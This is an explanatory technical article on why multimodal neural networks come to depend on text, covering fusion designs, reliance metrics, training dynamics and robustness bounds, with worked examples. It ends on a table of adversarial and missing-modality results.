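# Dominant-modality dependence in multimodal neural networks: how reliance on text makes models fragile, and how to test for it

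## What it means for a model to depend on one modality

A multimodal neural network computes its output from more than one kind of signal, such as text, sound and images. Dominant-modality dependence means that the output depends mostly on one of these signals, very often text, while the others have little effect. Such a network may still do well on standard tests. In a typical case, Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* that removing the language input from a trained model that rates the sentiment of video clips sharply reduced its performance, whereas removing the sound or the picture made no statistically significant difference.

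This kind of dependence does harm mainly when the text is incomplete or wrong. Outside the laboratory, this happens because connections drop, speech recognisers make mistakes, files get corrupted, and people withhold a signal to protect their privacy.

### Modality, encoder, representation, fusion

The survey *Multimodal Machine Learning* (Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency, 2017) defines a modality as the way in which something happens or is experienced. For a network, a modality, or channel, is more narrowly one kind of input signal. The survey concentrates on natural language, visual signals and vocal signals, which splits speech into two modalities. The network usually receives the spoken words as a transcript, which counts as text. It receives the pitch, loudness and rhythm of the voice separately, as audio. A video of one person talking therefore supplies three modalities: the words, the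 voice and the face.

These signals come in forms that a network cannot simply add together. A transcript is a short row of symbols, a recording is thousands of measurements a second, and a video is a stack of pixel grids. An encoder is the part of the network that turns one modality into a vector (a list of numbers) or a sequence of vectors, and what it produces is the representation of that input. Fusion is the step that combines the representations. Baltrušaitis and colleagues write the combined representation as

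$$x_m = f(x_1, \dots, x_n),$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the representations of the single modalities and $f$ is typically a neural network itself. Nothing in this formula obliges $f$ to make equal use of its arguments, or any use at all of some of them. Training settles that. The same survey names a drawback of joint representations built by neural networks: they have no natural way of handling a missing input, since $f$ expects all $n$.

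Fusion can happen at different points. *Multimodal Alignment and Fusion* (2024), a later survey, distinguishes joining raw data before a shared encoder, joining features after separate encoders, and joining the outputs of separate models. Small classifiers and large language models are both common in research on modality dependence. Both usually join features, so one example can illustrate both.

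### The example: sentiment in a four-second clip

Multimodal sentiment analysis is the task of judging from a short clip of someone speaking how positive or negative they feel. The words usually indicate this well, but not always. *MOSI* (Zadeh, Zellers and colleagues, 2016) gives the example "this movie was different", which could be praise or complaint until one sees the speaker frown. Voice and face can also contradict the words, as in sarcasm or suppressed emotion (Filippakopoulos, Kallioras and colleagues, 2026, *Segregate, Refine, Integrate*).

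*MOSI* introduced a dataset, now generally known as CMU-MOSI, that remains a standard test. It consists of 2,199 opinion clips cut from 93 YouTube videos by 89 speakers, most between 20 and 30 years old and all speaking English to a camera. The average clip lasts 4.2 seconds and contains 12 words. Five online workers rated each clip from −3 (strongly negative) to +3 (strongly positive), and their average rating is the label. Because the workers rated the video rather than a transcript alone, a frown could change the label even when the words gave no hint of it.

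Its successor, CMU-MOSEI, is about ten times larger. *Multimodal Language Analysis in the Wild* (Zadeh, Liang and colleagues, 2018) reports 23,453 sentences from 3,228 videos, covering 1,000 speakers, 250 topics and almost 66 hours. Three workers rated each sentence on the same seven-point sentiment scale and rated six emotions from 0 (no evidence) to 3. Counts in later papers differ slightly; for example, *DashFusion* (2025) uses a version with 22,856 clips.

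The model predicts the label. Researchers then report the correlation between predicted and actual scores, or reduce the scale to positive and negative and report accuracy or the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

### Two designs

MISA (Hazarika, Zimmermann and Poria, 2020), a classifier built to predict sentiment from video clips, clearly shows the usual steps for combining modalities. It receives each clip as three sequences of low-level features: one for the words, one for the sound (such as pitch and energy) and one for the face (such as the movements of facial muscles). A separate encoder reduces each sequence to a single vector of fixed size. MISA then projects each vector twice, once into a shared space meant to hold what the three modalities have in common, and once into a private space for what is specific to that modality. A self-attention layer recomputes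 each of the six resulting vectors as a weighted mixture of all six. Finally, MISA joins the six vectors end to end, and a small network turns the result into a sentiment score.

Other classifiers fuse the modalities differently, and some let them interact word by word rather than clip by clip. But they all encode each modality separately, fuse the results and produce a score. They also have a fixed place for each modality, so if the transcript is missing, something still has to fill its place, often a row of zeros.

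The second design starts from a language model, a network trained on text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, describe the blueprint that most current multimodal language models follow: pre-trained encoders for images and sound, a separately pre-trained language model, and a connector between them. LLaVA, an early and much-copied example by Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, has about the simplest connector possible. An image encoder produces features $Z_v$, and one trained matrix $W$ converts them:

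$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v.$$

The columns of $H_v$ have the same dimension as the vectors that represent words in the language model, so the model can process them as it processes words. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that LLaVA divides an image into 576 patches, turns each patch into one visual token, and places these tokens before the tokens of the user's text in a single sequence. The language model then fuses the image and text through its attention layers, which let later tokens use information from earlier ones.

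Sound works the same way. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes an audio encoder that emits one token for roughly every 160 milliseconds. At that rate, an average CMU-MOSI clip would become about 26 audio tokens alongside the text tokens for its dozen words. A few recent models, among them Gemma-4 12B and Inkling, drop the separate encoders and feed lightly processed pixels and sound directly into the language model. Harwath and colleagues found that the early layers in such models take over much of the encoder's job, so the term "encoder" is still useful there.

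Both designs can handle the same clip. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Multimodal Language Analysis?*, test large models on CMU-MOSI by putting the transcript and the video into a prompt and asking for one of a set of sentiment labels. Unlike a classifier's text input, this prompt contains the question as well as some of the evidence, so a tester who deletes all the text also deletes the task. Deleting the image leaves an ordinary text prompt, which is the kind of input the underlying language model learned to continue, so a fluent answer is not evidence that the model had an image to work from.

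### Informative, relied upon, and possible to do without

Three quantities are easy to confuse: how much information a modality carries about the right answer, how much a particular trained model relies on that modality, and how well that model would perform if the modality were absent.

Informativeness belongs to the data and the task, before anyone trains a model. It is not a single number either, because modalities overlap. Partial information decomposition, which *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) applies to models of images and text, divides what the two inputs reveal about the answer into four parts:

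$$I(Y; T, V) = R + U_T + U_V + S.$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, $T$ the text and $V$ the image. $R$ is redundant information, available from either input, as when a speaker smiles while saying "I loved it". $U_T$ and $U_V$ are the information unique to the text and to the image. A frown that accompanies "this movie was different", for example, belongs to $U_V$. $S$ is synergistic information, available only from both inputs together, as sarcasm often is. Without the text, any model has only $R + U_V$ to work with. The labels in the Chinese dataset CH-SIMS show some of this. *DashFusion* describes each clip as having one sentiment score for the whole and a separate score for each of the three modalities.

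Reliance belongs to the trained model. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, define it through a comparison of accuracies:

$$P(m) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{all modalities}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{all except } m),$$

which they then rescale so that different models and tasks are comparable. To take out modality $m$ they do not blank it. They give each test example the $m$ of another example drawn at random, so a clip keeps its own voice and face and receives a stranger's words. If accuracy stays where it was, the model was not using $m$ to get its answers right. *MSCR* (2026) uses a similar swap and adds a caution: the sensitivity of a prediction to the swap is a proxy for reliance on the modality, and does not measure the information the modality contains on its own. The opposite inference fails as well. Information can sit in a modality without the model exploiting it, a distinction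 that *Energy Vision--Language--Action* (2026), a benchmark for managing household energy, draws between modality use and modality availability.

In a hypothetical test of 100 clips, half positive and half negative, guessing gets about 50 right. A model trained only on the words gets 80, and one trained only on the face gets 65. Model A, trained on both, gets 82. Blanking the face leaves A's score at 82, so although the face is informative, A hardly relies on it. Blanking the words lowers A's score to 52, which is 13 below the face-only model's, because A never learned to use the information in the face.

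Model B also scores 82 on the intact clips. It gives the same answers as A and, like A, follows the words whenever there are any. But B scores 65 when the words are blank, because it has learned to fall back on the face. When the words are swapped for a stranger's, both models go wrong in the same way. The models rely equally on intact text even though they perform differently without it. So it matters whether a tester blanks a modality or swaps it. Blanking tests whether the model can do without the signal, while swapping also exposes the model to a plausible but false one.

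Heavy reliance on one modality is not a fault in itself. If the words convey most of the sentiment, a good model should rely on them.

### Three ways an input can go wrong

The harm depends on which modality suffers and in what manner.

Suppose someone records a film review on a windy street, and the speech recogniser returns a string of half-words. The text, which is the strong modality, is damaged, but the speaker still sounds annoyed and frowns, and a person watching without a transcript would have little trouble judging their opinion of the film. A model that depends on the transcript has lost most of what it normally uses, and may do no better than model A does with its words blanked.

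Suppose a newspaper archive has attached a caption about a street carnival to a photograph of a flooded street, and a reader asks an assistant what is going on. Both inputs are complete and free of noise, but the text, which is the strong modality, is false. The answer depends on arbitration, which is how the model settles on an answer when its modalities disagree, and a model that follows the text will describe a carnival.

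These two cases differ in the content the model receives, not in its cause. The same recogniser on the same windy street might drop only the word "not" from "I would not watch it again", leaving a well-formed sentence with the opposite meaning. This error belongs in the same category as the wrong caption. The difference matters in practice because gibberish and blanks can be detected from the text alone, while a well-formed falsehood cannot.

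The last case is a photo that fails to upload. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses the appraisal of used cars as an example of a judgement that draws on photographs, descriptions and technical specifications. If the only photo of a dented door is missing but the specifications are there, a model that depends on text returns much the same price as it would have with the photo. The photo is the weak modality because it has little influence on the answer, although for this car it held the most important fact. The model's accuracy over many cars may barely change, which looks like robustness, but the buyer receives a confident price with no sign that it takes no account of the bodywork.

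Average accuracy on clean data shows none of the three, because it covers only inputs in which the words $t$, the voice $a$ and the face $v$ are all intact and belong together. It leaves out inputs where a garbled transcript replaces $t$ with noise, a wrong caption replaces $t$ with some other text $t'$, or a failed upload removes $v$. Two models can therefore have the same average accuracy and behave quite differently on all of these inputs. As Mishra and colleagues note, task accuracy does not show which channel a prediction depended on.

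The standard datasets are also unusually clean by design. For CMU-MOSI, one expert transcribed every video by hand and a second corrected the transcripts. For CMU-MOSEI, Zadeh and colleagues took only videos with punctuated transcripts supplied by the uploaders, and 14 judges then checked the picture, sound and transcript, which cut the set from 5,000 videos to 3,228. These are sensible ways to build a dataset, but they remove much of the damaged input that a deployed model will encounter. The datasets still include undamaged clips in which the speaker's face reverses the sentiment of the words, but these clips have little effect on overall accuracy if they are rare. If they made up 4% of the clips, a model that ignored the face entirely would lose at most 4 percentage points of overall accuracy because of them.

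## How training makes text the dominant modality

Clips in which the speaker's face reverses the meaning of the words are probably as rare in training sets as in test sets, so a network that has already learned the words can reduce its training error only a little by also learning the face. This explains part of text's dominance, but jointly trained networks also fail to learn things about sound and images that the same encoders learn when trained alone. Researchers have proposed several causes, which can operate together. Most concern gradient descent or the training data and could affect any multimodal network. One applies only to networks built on a language model, because the language model has learned text long before training on images begins.

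### One error signal for every encoder

Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight of a network by a small amount to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The gradient gives the direction and size of each change. In *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (2022), Peng, Wei and colleagues derived the gradients for a network that encodes sound and images as separate vectors, joins them and passes the result to a final linear layer. The derivation is the same with text in place of images.

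For one clip, let $\varphi_t$ and $\varphi_a$ be the vectors from the text encoder and the audio encoder. The final layer computes a score for each class,

$$z = W_t\,\varphi_t + W_a\,\varphi_a + b,$$

and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The cross-entropy loss is $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Differentiating it with respect to the score of class $c$ gives

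$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y],$$

which is the predicted probability minus the label (1 for the correct class, 0 for every other). The chain rule then carries this error back to the weights $\theta_a$ of the audio encoder:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_a} = \left(\frac{\partial \varphi_a}{\partial \theta_a}\right)^{\!\top} W_a^{\top}\,(p - e_y),$$

where $e_y$ is the vector of labels. The text encoder's gradient has the same form, with $t$ for $a$. The two encoders share the factor $p - e_y$, and that factor depends on the sum of what both contribute. The audio encoder has no error signal of its own.

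Suppose a network classifies clips as positive or negative. At the start of training, it gives the correct class for a positive clip a probability of 0.5, so the error is 0.5 in size. The text encoder then learns that the word "loved" indicates a positive clip, and the probability rises to 0.95. The error is now 0.05, so if the other factors stay the same, the audio encoder's gradient is a tenth of what it was, although the audio encoder has learned nothing. The text encoder's gradient has also shrunk tenfold, but the text encoder has already learned to use the word. The same would happen with any modality, because whichever one the network learns first weakens the training signal for the others.

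The errors shrink more on some clips than on others. Suppose the text lifts the correct class to 0.95 on 80 of 100 training clips and leaves the other 20 at 0.5. The errors then add up to 14, compared with 50 if every clip were at 0.5, and 10 of those 14 come from the 20 clips whose words are ambiguous. The audio encoder therefore still learns something from clips like "this movie was different". But there are few of them, and a large network can memorise them instead of learning what annoyance sounds like.

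The same is true of models that predict a sentiment score with a squared-error loss, where the common factor is the predicted score minus the true score. In networks that mix the modalities through attention before the output, the other factors of the audio gradient also depend on the text, so the tenfold figure is no longer exact.

The evidence mostly fits the argument. On CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 short clips of actors expressing emotions, Peng and colleagues' audio-only network reached 52.5% accuracy and their image-only network 41.9%. The network trained on both reached 51.7%, slightly below audio alone. On the larger VGGSound dataset, the joint network reached 49.1%, against 44.3% for audio alone. Yet when they froze its encoders and trained a new classifier on each, both encoders did worse than encoders trained separately, and the gap was larger for images than for sound, the dominant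 modality here.

A weak gradient cannot be the full explanation, however. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, should cancel much of a uniform shrinkage, but with Adam the joint network scored only 49.7% on CREMA-D. Reducing the stronger modality's gradient raised accuracy to 59.0%, which fits that explanation, but adding random noise to the gradients without rebalancing them raised it to 60.2%.

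### Competition from random starting weights

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that joint training can leave an informative modality unlearned. Their simplified setting has $K$ classes and two modalities. In each modality, every class has its own feature, and an input is a mixture of a few features plus noise. The correct class's feature is usually the strongest, but with a small probability $\mu_r$ modality $r$ is "insufficient", meaning that features of wrong classes outweigh the correct one, as when a product photograph does not show what the product is for. The network has one layer of neurons for each modality, adds the layers' outputs and passes the sum to a fixed classifier.

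All weights start at small random values. For any given class, one modality's neurons will by chance point slightly more towards the right feature than the other's. If $\Gamma$ measures this alignment for the best neuron, then early in training it grows approximately as

$$\Gamma^{(t+1)} \approx \Gamma^{(t)} + \eta\,A\,\big(\Gamma^{(t)}\big)^{q-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ is roughly constant and $q$ is at least 3. The exponent comes from the activation function that Huang and colleagues chose, which is very flat near zero. It makes growth more than proportional, so small leads widen. With $q = 3$ and equally strong signals, let one modality start at 0.011 and the other at 0.010. By the time the leader reaches 1, the other has reached only about 0.1, and a 10% lead has become a tenfold one. At that point the leader predicts the class well, the loss falls, and the other modality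 stays near its starting point until training has almost converged.

Which modality leads depends on signal strength as well as initial alignment. The modality with the stronger signal is more likely to lead, but the other has a non-negligible chance even when its signal is far weaker.

Huang and colleagues' main theorem applies when the number of classes is large and the learning rate is small. Joint training reaches zero error on the training set, so training error does not reveal a problem. Yet with a probability that depends on how likely the other modality is to lead, an encoder taken from the joint network has a test error of at least $1/K$ when used alone. The same encoder trained by itself errs only on its insufficient inputs, which make up a share of about $\mu_r$. Huang and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the $1/K$ figure as almost random guessing, because guessing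 among $K$ classes gives an error of $1 - 1/K$. The theorem guarantees that the jointly trained encoder does worse than the one trained alone, but not that it falls to chance.

For the joint network as a whole, the test error comes to about

$$p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2,$$

where $p_r$ is the probability that modality $r$ takes the lead. Suppose titles are insufficient for 5% of products and photographs for 20%, and titles lead with probability 0.8. The joint error is then $0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 8\%$, which is worse than the 5% from titles alone. A network that had learned both modalities properly could fall back on whichever was sufficient.

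Huang and colleagues also trained real networks on about 600,000 products, each with a photograph and a title. One six-layer Transformer encoded the images, another encoded the text, and a linear classifier received the sum of their outputs. The better single-modality network outperformed the joint one. When they froze the jointly trained image encoder and fitted a new classifier to it, accuracy on some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", dropped to zero, although an image-only network had learned something about them. The text encoder suffered similar losses on other classes. Competition between modalities therefore need not make the same one dominant for every class. For text to dominate a whole task, it must have the stronger signal for most classes or some other advantage in training.

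The proof assumes shallow encoders with random starting weights. An encoder that has already learned good features elsewhere does not have to learn them during joint training, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is partly why pre-training helps multimodal models.

### How long a network uses one modality alone

The modality that falls behind may still catch up later. In *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023), Zhang, Latham and Saxe calculate how long this takes for networks that have several layers but no activation functions. The output of such a network is a linear function of its input, which makes the network simple enough to solve. Its training is still nonlinear because the layers multiply one another, so it can still learn one modality later than the other.

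In the smallest version, one number $x_t$ stands for the text and another, $x_a$, for the voice, and the network predicts

$$\hat{y} = u_2 u_1 x_t + v_2 v_1 x_a .$$

All four weights start near zero, and training reduces the squared error. The gradient of $v_1$ contains $v_2$ as a factor, and that of $v_2$ contains $v_1$, so each pathway starts slowly and then grows exponentially. The text pathway grows at a rate $c_t$, the covariance between $x_t$ and the correct answer, and the voice pathway at a rate $c_a$. If $c_t$ is larger, the network learns the text first, at a time $T_t$, while the voice pathway is still tiny. From then on the voice can grow only through its covariance with the error that the text leaves over, which is $c_a - r c_t / s$, where $r$ is the covariance between text and voice and $s$ is the variance of the text. The voice therefore arrives at a time $T_a$ given by

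$$\frac{T_a}{T_t} = 1 + \frac{c_t - c_a}{c_a - r c_t / s}.$$

The interval between $T_t$ and $T_a$ is the unimodal phase, during which the network behaves as if it had only one input. With $s = 1$, $c_t = 0.6$ and $c_a = 0.4$, and no correlation between text and voice, the network takes 1.5 times as long to learn from the voice as from the text. If their covariance is 0.5, it takes 3 times as long. A tone that mostly repeats the words therefore prolongs the phase, even though it is just as informative by itself. At a covariance of two thirds, the denominator reaches zero because the voice adds nothing to the text that a linear model could use.

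A network can learn one modality first merely because its features have larger numerical values, even if that modality is no more useful than the others. For example, doubling the scale of $x_t$ doubles $c_t$, so the network learns the text sooner, although the scaling adds no information.

Zhang, Latham and Saxe show that the later the modalities are fused, the longer the unimodal phase lasts. If they are fused at the first layer, the network computes $\hat{y} = w(u x_t + v x_a)$ with a common weight $w$. Once learning from text has made $w$ large, the gradient of $v$ is also large, so the network learns the voice without a separate phase. If each modality has its own stack of layers, the gradient of every voice weight is a product of other voice weights that are all still close to zero. Classifiers such as MISA, which encode each modality separately before joining them, are late-fusion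 designs in this sense.

With plenty of data, the text-only phase eventually ends. It can become permanent when the network has so many parameters relative to its data that it can fit the training answers from the text alone, partly by memorising noise. The training error then disappears before the voice pathway has grown.

The formula does not account for interactions between cues. Suppose the answer is positive only when exactly one of two vocal cues is present. If the cues are independent and each is equally likely to be present or absent, neither covaries with the answer, so the linear theory predicts a learning rate of zero for both. An ordinary nonlinear network can still learn the rule. Sarcasm poses the same difficulty for the formula. The theory's results carry over to nonlinear networks only in certain settings.

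### Greedy learning in trained networks

In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) looked for the same pattern in full-sized networks. Their greedy learner hypothesis is that a jointly trained network comes to rely on the modality it learns from fastest and then does not learn from the others.

They tested it on networks with two branches, one per modality, which exchange information at several layers and each make a prediction. To see how much a branch needs the other, they replaced the incoming information with its average over the training set and measured the accuracy again. The conditional utilization rate of modality $m_1$ given $m_0$ is

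$$u(m_1 \mid m_0) = \frac{A(f_0) - A(f_0')}{A(f_0)},$$

where $A(f_0)$ is the accuracy of the $m_0$ branch with information from $m_1$, and $A(f_0')$ its accuracy without. A network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images had a rate of 0.63 for depth given colour, and 0.01 for colour given depth. If both branches had started at 80%, cutting them off from each other would have left the colour branch at about 30% and the depth branch at 79%.

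To separate chance from real differences between modalities, Wu and colleagues ran a control experiment in which they trained a network many times on two copies of the same input, varying the learning rate and starting weights. Individual networks sometimes used one copy much more than the other, but neither copy was favoured on average, as expected from random starting weights. With two different modalities, one was favoured on average, by about 0.4 for gestures, 0.3 for a synthetic digit task and 0.1 for front and rear views of 3D objects. The small imbalance between the views fits their nearly equal difficulty (89% and 88% when learned separately).

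Wu and colleagues also measured learning speed during training, as the size of the gradients relative to the weights. The imbalance in learning speed closely followed the imbalance in utilization rates. This supports the hypothesis but does not show which imbalance causes the other, since a branch that the network uses more will also receive different gradients.

Pressure towards simple solutions worsens the imbalance between modalities. When Wu and colleagues added a penalty that drives weights towards zero, stronger penalties led to greater imbalance on the 3D objects. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) traces a similar failure to the fusion layers. Single neurons there respond to features from several modalities, which entangles those features, and neural networks tend towards low-rank solutions, which use few independent combinations of features. On this account,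 the fusion layers can lose a modality even if its encoder provides useful information.

### Overfitting at different speeds

An earlier explanation concerned when to stop training. In *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) reported that the best single-modality network beat the joint one in all their experiments, across several combinations of modalities. They attributed this to overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training examples but not on new ones. A joint network has more parameters and so overfits more easily. Its modalities also overfit at different rates, which means the best time to stop training differs between them.

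Suppose a text encoder performs best after 3 passes through the data and a video encoder after 15. Stopping after 3 passes leaves the video encoder undertrained, while continuing to 15 gives the text encoder 12 more passes to memorise its examples. If the text contributes most of the accuracy, stopping early will tend to give the best overall score.

Later results suggest the failure is less universal than it seemed in 2019. As these accuracies show, joint training often does slightly better than the best single modality.

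| Dataset | Inputs | Best single modality | Joint training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | sound, images | 52.5% | 51.7% | Peng and colleagues |
| VGGSound | sound, images | 44.3% | 49.1% | Peng and colleagues |
| ModelNet40 | front and rear views | 89.3% | 90.1% | Wu and colleagues |
| NVGesture | colour video, depth | 77.6% | 79.8% | Wu and colleagues |

A gain of this kind does not rule out dominance. On the gesture dataset NVGesture, the network made almost no use of colour once it had depth data.

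### Answers that the question gives away

So far text has had no special status, and several of these experiments used no text. Visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about an image, shows one reason text often dominates. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) argued in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that regularities in language are a simpler signal to learn than images, so models ignore the image and seem more capable than they are.

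People who write questions while looking at a picture tend to ask about things in it. Goyal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every question in the VQA dataset that begins "Do you see a" gives an accuracy of 87%, without using the image or the rest of the question. On the Visual7W dataset, a model that received only the questions scored 46.2%, and adding the image raised this to just 52.1%. Such regularities in questions and answers are called language priors.

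The shared error signal explains why a prior, once learned, is hard to unlearn. If the network learns to answer "yes" with a probability of 0.87, the error on the many questions where "yes" is right falls from 0.5 to 0.13 before the image encoder contributes anything. Questions where "yes" is wrong produce a large error, but there are few of them, and the image encoder has to learn to recognise many kinds of objects from those few.

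To remove the prior, Goyal and colleagues showed annotators a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original. The annotators picked an image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Each question then appears with two images and two answers, so a model that ignores the image cannot get both right. Existing models did markedly worse on the balanced data. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2018) rearranged the VQA data so that, for each type of question, the common answers in training differed from those in the test. Accuracy again fell substantially. Both results are strong evidence that the models had learned the priors, since the images were no harder than before.

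An experiment without language isolates the mechanism. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues paired each grey image of a handwritten digit with a coloured one, whose colour strongly indicated the digit in training but only weakly in the test. A network trained on the grey images alone reached 99.1% test accuracy. A network given both images reached 45.3%, because it had learned to rely on the colour instead of the grey images.

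Text can become dominant in both sentiment analysis and visual question answering, but for different reasons. In a transcript, the words "I loved it" are real evidence of how the speaker feels. A question that begins "Do you see a" is not evidence of what is in a particular picture, but a model can learn which answer usually follows it. Only this learned prior misleads the model as soon as the usual pattern of answers changes.

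### Language models that learned text first

Multimodal language models have another cause of text dominance, unequal pretraining, which the theories above leave out because they start from random weights. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Language Overrules* that the language model has usually learned from trillions of text tokens, and the image encoder from less data. The multimodal stage can use even less. To build LLaVA, Liu and colleagues trained the connector on about 595,000 image–caption pairs, then trained the connector and the language model together on about 158,000 examples of instructions with answers.

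By the gradient argument, this head start probably weakens the connector's training signal. The model learns by predicting each token of the answer, and the error at each token is again the predicted probability minus the label. When it learns the caption "a man is riding a horse", a pre-trained language model can predict "is" and the second "a" from the preceding words alone. The errors on these tokens are close to zero from the first training step, so they provide almost no training signal for the connector. "Horse" does depend on the picture, but the language model has already narrowed the choice to things that people ride. In a classifier that starts from random weights, text has to be learned before the other modalities to become dominant, but here the language model has already learned it when multimodal training starts.

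This is an inference from the mathematics, and few studies have tested it directly. Wu, Tang and colleagues name text-heavy pre-training and shortcuts in the data as causes of text dominance, but they take both from earlier work and vary neither in their experiments. They instead examine a different cause, the large number of redundant tokens that images and sound add to the input. They also found that text received disproportionate attention in audio and time-series models even without extra redundancy, and suggested that putting essential instructions in the text prompt contributes to this. They could not separate that effect from the effect of the pre-training data's composition.

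One of their results is evidence that text-heavy pre-training is not enough by itself to make text dominant. GraphGPT-7B, which also combines a language model with another kind of input, gave each text token about a fifth as much attention as it gave each graph token. If text-heavy pre-training always made text dominant, we would expect text tokens to get more attention than graph tokens. The result does not prove that the graph dominated, because attention is an imperfect guide to what decides an answer.

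A clean test would compare models that differ only in how much text their backbones were trained on before seeing any images, but this would take a lot of compute. A test that needs less compute is to fine-tune the connector and the language model separately and see which changes the preference for text. If the preference comes from the language model, training the connector alone should do little to reduce it, however good the image features become.

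## Why dependence on one modality makes a model fragile

An imbalance between modalities also affects how easily a faulty input can change a network's answer. In *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) worked out how large a change to the inputs must be before it can alter the answer, and how that threshold depends on the balance between modalities. Their main result covers the same design as the gradient argument above, in which two encoders produce vectors that are joined and passed to a linear classifier.

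### How much change an answer survives

Suppose such a network correctly rates a clip as positive. The answer holds as long as the score for "positive" exceeds the score for "negative". Because the last layer is linear, the difference between the two scores is a sum of one term for each modality and a constant:

$$s = c_1 z_1 + c_2 z_2 + b.$$

Let modality 1 be the text and modality 2 the audio. The margin $z_m$ is the signed distance from the clip's representation in modality $m$ to the boundary where that modality favours neither class. It is positive if the modality favours the right class and negative if it favours the wrong one. The integration factor $c_m$ is the weight the classifier gives this margin. If $w_m$ is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors for modality $m$, and $\varphi_m$ is the representation, then $c_m = \lVert w_m \rVert$ and $z_m = w_m \cdot \varphi_m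 / c_m$. The constant $b$ is the same for every clip.

The bound also needs the sensitivity $t_m$, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. It is the most that the margin can move for each unit of change in the input:

$$|z_m(x) - z_m(x')| \le t_m \lVert x - x' \rVert .$$

To alter the answer, a perturbation has to bring $s$ down to zero. If the text changes by $d_1$ and the audio by $d_2$, then $s$ falls by at most $c_1 t_1 d_1 + c_2 t_2 d_2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is never more than the total size of the change, $\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2}$, times $\sqrt{(c_1 t_1)^2 + (c_2 t_2)^2}$. Any perturbation that alters the answer must therefore have a size of at least

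$$\frac{c_1 z_1 + c_2 z_2 + b}{\sqrt{(c_1 t_1)^2 + (c_2 t_2)^2}} .$$

If only modality $m$ changes, the denominator is $c_m t_m$. The numerator is the same whichever modality changes, so the guarantee is weakest for the modality with the largest $c_m t_m$. With more than two classes, the guarantee is the smallest value over all the incorrect classes.

Dominance affects the bound in two ways. The weaker modality's margin stays small, because joint training leaves its encoder with little error to learn from. The dominant modality's factor grows, which magnifies every movement of its margin. With $b = 0$, the bound for a change to the text alone can be rewritten as

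$$\frac{1}{t_1}\left(z_1 + \frac{c_2}{c_1}\, z_2\right).$$

A text-only model with the same margin would have the bound $z_1 / t_1$. The rest of the multimodal model's bound is the protection that the audio adds, which vanishes if the audio's margin is small or the text's factor is much larger than the audio's. A model that depends completely on text is then as easy to disrupt as one that has no audio. However, if the audio favors the wrong class, $z_2$ is negative, and relying more on the text makes the answer safer.

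### A skewed and a balanced model

As an invented example, let $t = 1$ for both modalities and $b = 0$. A skewed model has $c = 3$ and $z = 2$ for text, and $c = 1$ and $z = 0.2$ for audio. A balanced model has $c = 2$ for both, with margins of 2 for text and 1.5 for audio. The two models have learned the words equally well.

| | Skewed | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference with both inputs intact | 6.2 | 7 |
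| Bound for a change to text alone | 2.07 | 3.5 |
| Bound for a change to audio alone | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Bound for a change to both | 1.96 | 2.47 |
| Score difference with text zeroed | 0.2 | 3 |
| Score difference with audio zeroed | 6 | 4 |

On the intact clip the models look alike. Without the text, the skewed model still gives the right answer, but only just, and a change of 0.2 in the audio could now reverse it. Balance has a price too, since the balanced model's guarantee against changes to the audio is lower. (Zeroing here means that the representation becomes a zero vector. A real encoder given a blank input may produce something else.)

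Correcting only one of the two effects helps less than correcting both. Giving the skewed model equal factors of 2, without improving its audio margin, raises the bound for text from 2.07 to 2.2 and leaves 0.4 when the text is gone. Raising its audio margin to 1.5, without changing the factors, raises the bound to 2.5 and leaves 1.5 when the text is gone.

The example also shows how the effects of garbled, false and missing inputs differ. A garbled transcript pushes the text margin towards zero, where the skewed model's score difference is also close to zero. A well-formed but false transcript can push the margin below zero. At a text margin of −1, the skewed model answers wrongly, with a score difference of −2.8, while the balanced model's is still 1. At −2 both are wrong, so balance protects only against mildly misleading text. Losing the audio lowers the skewed model's score difference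 only from 6.2 to 6, so the score is of little use for detecting that an input is missing.

### An experiment in which sound dominates

The same argument applies when the dominant modality is not text. Yang and colleagues tested it on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of about 22,000 ten-second clips of 31 human actions, such as playing instruments. On these clips, a jointly trained network relies more on sound than on images. They attacked one modality at a time with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the loss, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. They also removed each modality completely. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary joint training and three alternatives.

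| Training | Intact | Images attacked | Sound attacked | Images missing | Sound missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 64.3% | 61.6% | 11.0% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Adversarial | 65.6% | 63.2% | 36.9% | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| CRMT | 75.8% | 68.2% | 32.7% | 56.0% | 59.1% |
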